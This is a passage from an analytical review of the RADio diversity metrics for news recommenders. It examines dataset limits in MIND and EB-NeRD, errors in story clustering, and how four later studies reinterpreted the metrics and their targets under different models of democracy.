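All the scores on these three metrics therefore come from how a recommender orders the articles. If MSN displayed thirty articles on a visit and they mentioned only one party, every recommender would score zero on Representation for that visit.

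MSN's own selection matters a great deal, as the category shares in Vrijenhoek's study show:

| Category | All articles in MIND | Displayed to users | LSTUR's top eight | NRMS's top eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 31% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Sports | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Lifestyle | 4% | 17% | 17% | 19% |

Most of the fall in news and nearly all of the rise in lifestyle happened before the recommenders received the articles. RADio could have measured these earlier changes if $P$ had been everything MSN published that day instead of the articles displayed on one visit. A newsroom that uses RADio on its own data can define $P$ that way.

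### Matching the scores to models of democracy

The scores are meant to help an outlet choose a recommender that fits its view of democracy. In 2022, Vrijenhoek and colleagues gave the example of a public broadcaster that follows the Participatory model, which they said calls for low Fragmentation and low Activation. They wrote that the neural recommenders would suit this broadcaster better because their recommendations show both.

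This example is weak. The paper's table of expected values lists "Medium" for Activation under the Participatory model. Fragmentation of 0.88 to 0.90 is low only compared with the random recommender's 0.94, and the "most popular" recommender does just as well. The example also leaves out topic Calibration, which should be high under this model. The neural recommenders are the worst choice of the six on that metric.

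The 2024 article replaces the broadcaster with an organisation that wants to help users find topics that interest them. Such an organisation needs low topic Calibration, which the neural recommenders provide. This is correct, but an outlet could have guessed it because the systems learn to predict clicks.

Both versions keep a second example, a small section called "A different perspective" that follows the Critical model and so needs high scores on Representation and Alternative Voices. Random recommendations score highest on both metrics, but Vrijenhoek and colleagues call the conclusion that random suits the Critical model "moot". They suggest that developers adjust their algorithms or optimise them directly for these metrics, rather than shuffle the news. Optimising for high divergence alone would be risky, because a list can diverge from the pool in either direction.

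Another oddity is that random scores highest on all three metrics that compare the list with the pool. Both papers state that a random recommender should reflect the pool, which would imply low scores. Random's Representation score is about twice that of any other recommender, and under KL it is at least nine times as high.

Part of this comes from averaging. The 2024 article shows that the random recommender's top-five lists, taken together, have almost the same mix of topics as the displayed articles, with 23 per cent news and 16 per cent sports in both. But RADio scores each list separately and then averages the scores, and a single short list is nearly always unbalanced. If half the pool mentions party A and half party B, the random recommender will put A first for half the readers and B first for the rest, so each reader's list leans towards one party even though the lists are balanced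 overall.

This explains why random does not score zero, but not why it scores so much higher than the neural recommenders, whose top-ten lists are just as short. Neither paper explains this gap. Until it is explained, it is unsafe to treat random as a neutral baseline on these three metrics, or to conclude from the gap that the neural recommenders preserve the pool's balance.

### How far to trust the proxies

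Vrijenhoek and colleagues could not check the quality of their pipeline because no one had labelled the MIND articles with the correct viewpoints, events or minority speakers. They found that metrics with simple inputs, such as topic Calibration, show clear patterns across recommenders, while those with complicated inputs do not. They say the pipeline was meant to demonstrate the framework, and that others can replace any part of it without changing the formula. They suggest that editorial teams help evaluate Activation, Representation and Alternative Voices.

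Story clustering is the part that researchers have since tested most directly. *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* (Polimeno, Reuver and colleagues, 2023), which Vrijenhoek co-wrote, compared several clustering methods on 1,031 news articles that people had already sorted into seven events, including a dam disaster in Brazil and Ireland's abortion vote. It scored them by V-measure, which is 1 if every cluster contains a single event and every event is in a single cluster. The word-matching method from the 2021 DART paper, which is close to the one in RADio, scored 0.161. A method that compares texts by meaning, using the language model SentenceBERT, scored 0.881.

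They then simulated 1,000 readers with seven articles each to find out how such errors affect Fragmentation, computed with the 2021 formula.

| Clustering | All readers follow the same events | Mixed | Readers follow separate events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Word matching (2021) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

With word matching, readers who share all their news look almost as fragmented as readers who share very little. This casts doubt on RADio's Fragmentation scores, which are all between 0.88 and 0.94. They might reflect real differences between readers' news, or a clustering method that fails to recognise two reports of the same event. SentenceBERT is a large improvement, but it still gives 0.31 where the true score is zero. Polimeno and colleagues therefore advise using Fragmentation only for comparisons, such as between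 two groups, and never to declare that a group's fragmentation is low. Their test was also fairly easy, since it used seven big events that have little to do with one another, yet the method still mixed up some articles about the WikiLeaks trial with articles about two data scandals.

### How far to trust the data

MIND contains little of the news that the DART metrics are about, and better tools would not change that. Vrijenhoek counted the news and finance categories as hard news and found that they make up 36 per cent of the articles in MIND, 30 per cent of those that MSN displayed and about 26 per cent of the top eight from LSTUR. Only 17 per cent of the items in the news category are about politics. If the same share holds for the recommended news, a list of ten articles contains a politics article less than half the time. Representation then depends on a few names, some from articles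 about other subjects.

Vrijenhoek sees some value in soft news, citing research suggesting that it can lead people towards more active political participation, but objects that the dataset contains too little hard news to show whether readers get a balanced view of it.

Another weakness is that the validation set, which Vrijenhoek analysed, covers only one day, 15 November 2019. Returning users came back within hours, so the data cannot show whether a recommender narrows or widens anyone's reading over time. One day's events can also skew the results. In the 2024 article, Vrijenhoek and colleagues report that sports made up 25 per cent of clicks in the validation set but only 13 per cent in the six-day training set.

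Researchers still use MIND despite these problems. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) report that 98 of the 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender used it. They also report that the links to the full articles had stopped working by May 2025. MIND's public release contains titles and abstracts but not the full texts, so anyone without a saved copy can no longer repeat RADio's enrichment steps.

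The other commonly used datasets also have gaps. EB-NeRD, from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, is the only one of the four most popular datasets to include full texts, and it comes with sentiment scores. But only 28,000 of its 125,000 articles are in the news category, and Ekstra Bladet deliberately chose a period without an election for the data. None of the four datasets has labels for the viewpoints in its articles.

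For research on diversity, van Drunen and Vrijenhoek want data with more political news, detailed labels for viewpoint and style, and readers who return over a long period. They doubt that one dataset could ever be enough, because parties and social groups differ between countries and change over time. A recommender that learned to balance Democrats and Republicans would be of little use in the Netherlands. Because media companies have little reason to pay for such data, van Drunen and Vrijenhoek argue that European governments, which have a legal duty to protect media diversity, should support its creation.

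## Later versions and use by other researchers

RADio's formula leaves several choices to its users. In the 2024 journal article, Vrijenhoek and colleagues examined how much those choices matter by computing topic Calibration in six ways on MIND recommendations. Calibration suited the test because MIND supplies the category labels, so mistakes in the enrichment pipeline could not affect the scores. They used the six days of training data instead of the one-day validation set. Because the recommenders had already learned from the clicks in that data, the results can be used to compare versions of the metric but not to judge the quality of the algorithms.

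| Version of Calibration | Result |
|---|---|
| Each list against the reader's history, plotted over time | Averages around 0.6, with clear differences between recommenders |
| The same, but new clicks extend the history | Slightly lower and mostly steadier |
| The current list plus the top five of every earlier list, with recent lists counting more | Falls over time |
| Subcategories, such as American football instead of sports | Averages around 0.8, with roughly the same pattern |
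| Average score for each reader | Reveals readers whose lists are consistently far from their history |
| Each list against the general mix of articles | Reveals readers whose lists are far from what the outlet usually offers |

A short list can cover only a few subcategories, so it looks further from a long reading history. The rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore does not mean the recommender serves readers any worse.

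The third version seems fairer to a newsroom than scoring each list separately, because it may be impossible for any list to match a reader's usual mix on the day of a major event. But scores improve partly because a larger set of articles is more likely to include the reader's minor interests. The random recommender uses no information about the reader, yet its score still fell by 0.03, compared with 0.06 for the neural recommenders, so about half of the neural recommenders' improvement may come from counting more articles.

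### How to choose a metric

Vrijenhoek and colleagues reduce the design of a metric to three questions: which feature matters, which distribution to compare the list with, and whether the divergence should be low, high or something else.

They propose that a news organisation start by bringing together developers, editors and the managers who decide how many clicks to give up for diversity. This group agrees on what the recommender is for and then answers the three questions. For example, topics should diverge little from readers' history if the goal is to help them find relevant articles, while perspectives should diverge a lot if the goal is to show them new ones. If the outlet wants both, the group has to explain how the two aims conflict. Developers also need to explain what they can measure, and everyone has to agree on the simplifications.

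Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn that without this work a metric can become "ethics-washing", a number that exists only to meet a formal requirement. Outside parties could also exploit it to promote their own content. They recommend using RADio alongside existing measures such as accuracy. Ideally, developers would also optimise recommenders for it, but most diversification methods compare articles in pairs, while a divergence applies to a whole list.

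Vrijenhoek then published RADio- (2024), a simplified codebase without the enrichment pipeline. Users supply already labeled articles and choose the feature, the context, the divergence measure and whether to discount by rank. The DART metrics remain only as examples. The accompanying paper swaps the letters P and Q, which does not change the result under JS divergence but would under KL.

In the test on a smaller version of MIND, the most-popular and random baselines had nearly the same mean topic Calibration (0.665 and 0.662) and showed similar patterns over the day. They differed when Vrijenhoek averaged the scores for each reader, which suggests that popular articles fit some readers' habits better than others'.

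Vrijenhoek also argues in the paper that an organisation should prefer a simple, imperfect metric that it fully understands, because people can criticise and improve it. Off-the-shelf large language models are easy to use, but the organisation neither controls them nor knows exactly how they work. This argument is good for simple definitions but weaker for simple tools, because the easily understood word-matching method performed far worse than the opaque language model in the clustering test by Polimeno and colleagues.

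### Four studies that used RADio

By 2025 other researchers were using the metrics to test their own recommenders. In *Informfully Recommenders*, Heitz, Li and colleagues (2025) built all five metrics into an open-source toolkit that also labels articles for sentiment, political parties and events. Largely the same team, from the University of Zurich, used the toolkit in *D-RDW* (Li, Heitz and colleagues, 2025) to test a recommender that fills each list according to quotas set by editors. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (Hardy, Padó and colleagues, 2026) deals with an earlier stage, where software picks a small set of candidates from thousands of articles. In *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) varied the angle from which the recommended articles were written.

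| Study | Data | Metrics | Rank discount | Feature for Representation | Reading of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heitz and colleagues | EB-NeRD (Danish), MIND, NeMig (German articles on migration) | All five | None | Political parties | Each metric has a target of 0 or 1 |
| Li and colleagues | EB-NeRD | All five | None | Political parties | Same targets |
| Hardy and colleagues | MIND | All five | None | Media frames | Targets of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the model of democracy |
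| Dattawad and colleagues | EB-NeRD, NPR (Brazilian) | Calibration, Representation, Activation | Calibration only | Media frames | Higher usually means more diverse |

### Scoring without rank

Three of the four studies turned off the rank discount, which RADio's formula allows. Without the discount, three metrics in the original experiment would have been zero for complete lists, but these studies select articles from a much larger pool. Li and colleagues chose 20 articles from more than 4,400 because half the visits in their data offered 11 articles or fewer. Their unranked scores therefore measure which articles the recommender selects.

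Hardy and colleagues have a good reason to ignore rank, because another program will reorder their candidates later. That reason is weaker for a finished list of 20 articles, where a recommender could put every article about the opposition at the bottom without changing its score.

The new set-up also changes the results on MIND. In the experiments of Heitz and colleagues, LSTUR scores 0.620 on topic Calibration and the random baseline scores 0.618, so LSTUR loses the advantage it had in the original study. NRMS keeps its advantage, with a score of 0.559. The random baseline no longer stands out on Representation. It scores 0.301, while the neural recommenders score between 0.280 and 0.305; in the original study, its score was about twice theirs.

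Fragmentation also changes. The original scores for the neural recommenders were almost identical, but Heitz and colleagues report 0.443 for NPA, 0.503 for LSTUR and 0.712 for NRMS. They changed the pool, the list length, the discount and the method of grouping stories all at once, so it is impossible to tell which change matters most. But the differences show that a recommender's RADio score applies only to the set-up in which it was measured.

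### New features under old names

Hardy et al. and Dattawad et al. both measure Representation with media frames, the angles that articles emphasise, such as economics, morality or crime. The three questions are meant to allow such a choice of feature. Frames may reveal more about an article than the names of the politicians in it, but like the names, they are not viewpoints. An article that supports the asylum law because it saves money and one that opposes it because it eliminates jobs would both have an economic frame.

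Hardy and colleagues also use frames for Alternative Voices, and compare them with the reader's history instead of the pool. The metric was meant to show whether people from marginalised groups are heard, but in this version a list that quotes only government ministers can score high if its frames are unfamiliar to the reader. This makes it a form of Calibration that uses frames instead of topics. It could be a useful measure of new perspectives, but it needs another name, since a high score no longer supports the Critical model's aim of amplifying marginalised voices.

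They also made two less visible changes. Activation now compares the list's tone with that of the reader's history, so it no longer shows whether the recommender selects calmer or angrier articles than the outlet publishes. Fragmentation uses subcategories instead of events, so two readers who follow different elections may appear to see the same news.

The frames also come from classification software that makes many mistakes. Dattawad and colleagues report an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.68 on English articles and 0.48 on Portuguese ones. The classifier was especially weak on morality, fairness and quality of life, three frames that together make up 53 per cent of its labels in EB-NeRD and 40 per cent in NPR. Dattawad and colleagues warn that such errors may distort their scores.

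### When a high score becomes the goal

RADio treats a high divergence as neither better nor worse in itself than a low one. Heitz et al. and Li et al. instead give each metric a fixed target of 1 for Activation and Representation and 0 for the rest. Li et al. explain that they aim for large divergence because the article pool in EB-NeRD is unbalanced, so a balanced list must differ from it. About 79 per cent of the articles in the pool mention no party, under 3 per cent mention only governing parties and under 1 per cent mention only the opposition.

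Their recommender, D-RDW, starts from a network that links readers to the articles they clicked. It follows links from a reader to an article, then to another reader of that article, and then to another article that person read. It chooses 20 of the articles it reaches so that the list meets quotas. In this experiment, 15 per cent of the list mentions governing parties, 15 per cent the opposition, 15 per cent both, 15 per cent independent or foreign parties, and 40 per cent no parties. Other quotas cover sentiment.

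Such a list must differ from the pool, but more difference is not necessarily better, as the results on EB-NeRD show. The party Gini coefficient in the last column measures inequality between the five party groups. It is 0 when all groups have equal shares and 0.250 for the quotas above.

| System | Representation | Party Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| Random | 0.366 | 0.873 |
| LSTUR | 0.372 | 0.874 |
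| LSTUR, reordered to meet the quotas | 0.546 | 0.250 |
| D-RDW | 0.556 | 0.250 |
| LSTUR, reordered during a simulated visit | 0.743 | 0.850 |

The two systems that reach the desired balance score about 0.55 on Representation. The system in the last row demotes articles similar to those the simulated reader has just clicked. It comes closest to the Representation target, although its lists are almost as unbalanced as LSTUR's. A score of 1 is impossible because the list would have to share no category with the pool it came from.

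Li and colleagues say that D-RDW follows the Deliberative model, for which the original table recommends low Activation, but their quotas make 40 per cent of the list strongly positive or strongly negative, compared with 12 per cent of the pool. They interpret the model as calling for diverse emotions, whereas Helberger's version favours sober articles.

A low Alternative Voices score means only that minority voices have nearly the same share in the recommended list as in the pool. Heitz and colleagues misread it when they write that one of their systems gives minority positions the most exposure because it has the lowest score, 0.038.

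Both teams could fix this within RADio by using their quotas as the context distribution. A list that matched the quotas exactly would then score 0, and any departure from them would raise the score. The teams have already defined the quotas, so they would need no new data.

D-RDW has advantages that don't depend on how one interprets the metrics. Editors can understand and change its quotas. The team estimates that training it takes about 3 watt-seconds of energy per reader, compared with more than 300 for each neural model. It predicts clicks about as well as the neural models do, though none of the systems does much better than chance on this dataset.

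### Turning models of democracy into a grade

Hardy and colleagues go further and grade each system on how well it fits each model of democracy. They replace "Low", "Medium" and "High" in the original table with targets of 0, 0.5 and 1, and compute:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - |v_i - t_i|\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is the system's value on metric $i$, $t_i$ is the target, and $n$ is the number of metrics relevant to the model. Vrijenhoek and colleagues had written that RADio was not meant to provide "thresholds or strict guidelines", and the results show the problems that using such targets can cause.

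One of the systems finds articles similar to the average of what a reader has read before. It gets the highest grade on the Liberal model (0.604), as one would expect, but also on the Critical model (0.570). Hardy and colleagues suggest that its articles are generic enough to challenge dominant narratives. A simpler explanation seems to be that the grade is an average of several metrics. The system's Activation score of 0.627, by far the highest in the study, makes up for its having the lowest score on Alternative Voices, the metric closest to the Critical model's purpose.

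Their own system predicts the features of the article a reader will probably open next, reverses some of them, and searches for articles that match the result. Designers can set how many of five features to reverse and how often. Always reversing all five gives the system its best Critical grade, 0.549, up from 0.513 with no reversals. A Critical recommender should favour strongly emotional articles over neutral ones, but for one type of reader whose results they show in detail, 55 per cent of the articles recommended with this setting are neutral in tone, and the share of strongly emotional ones falls.

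The grades also don't reflect a difference in how Representation should be measured for two of the models. Hardy and colleagues say they compare frames with an even split for the Deliberative model, which is a sensible use of RADio because that model calls for equal representation. The Participatory model calls for a comparison with the pool. Yet when the system always reverses four features, the same Representation value, 0.474, reproduces both its Deliberative grade of 0.561 and its Participatory grade of 0.615, so at least one of the two grades seems to use the wrong distribution.

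Hardy and colleagues present control over the recommendations as their main contribution, and do not claim that their system beats every alternative. The settings do change what readers are recommended, even if the scores don't reliably show whether the change serves democracy.

### A clearer test of direction

Dattawad and colleagues interpret divergence more carefully. They generally treat higher divergence as greater diversity, but state that the right direction depends on an outlet's goals. Their recommender adds to its usual ranking a weighted score for how similar an article's frames are to those in the reader's history. A negative weight favours unfamiliar frames, and a positive weight favours familiar ones.

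On the Brazilian data, moving the weight from 0 to −1 raises frame Calibration from 0.688 to 0.785 and Representation from 0.451 to 0.498. It also sharply lowers the chance that the system ranks a clicked article above an unclicked one, from 78 to 67 per cent.

The Danish results are harder to interpret because frame Calibration rises with either weight, from 0.630 to 0.655 at −1 and to 0.659 at +1. Representation is also highest at +1. Favouring familiar frames can apparently exaggerate a reader's habits so much that the recommendations differ more from both the reading history and the pool of available articles. Anyone who treated higher scores as greater diversity would conclude that more personalisation had made the news more diverse.

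Dattawad and colleagues also counted how many frames in each list were new to the reader, which avoids this ambiguity. At a weight of −1, lists averaged 1.8 new frames in Brazil but only 0.2 in Denmark, where readers had already seen nearly 12 of the 15 frames.

They also trained each model five times with different random seeds, which the original RADio study did not do. The scores usually varied by less than 0.005, so differences of 0.02 between recommenders may be real in a set-up like theirs, though this does not show that a reader would notice them.

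### Who should define the metric

In all four studies, the researchers chose the features and targets themselves. Li and colleagues stress that theirs is one of many possible choices. For newsrooms that want to choose their own, Vrijenhoek recommends starting from *Diversity of What?*, a 2024 study in which Vrijenhoek and others interviewed media professionals. The researchers sorted the many meanings of diversity they heard into goals, aspects and contexts. Aspects and contexts correspond closely to RADio's feature and context distribution, while the goal determines whether divergence should be high or low. Vrijenhoek adds that readers should also have a say, because they know what they value in the news.

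In the 2026 doctoral thesis, Vrijenhoek argues that the answer will differ between a commercial outlet and a public broadcaster, and between the Netherlands and Brazil. Vrijenhoek adds that newsrooms often have little influence on the answer because technical and editorial teams tend to work separately and business departments press developers for quick results.

One of the thesis's three research questions is what must be in place before organisations adopt diversity metrics. Its final study covers workshops at Ekstra Bladet that aimed to build metrics together with participants. Ekstra Bladet's clicks had increased substantially after it introduced its recommender, but its developers also found that models with similar accuracy could promote very different kinds of content. Three of the four studies above used data from the same newspaper, with targets set by researchers instead of its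 newsroom.
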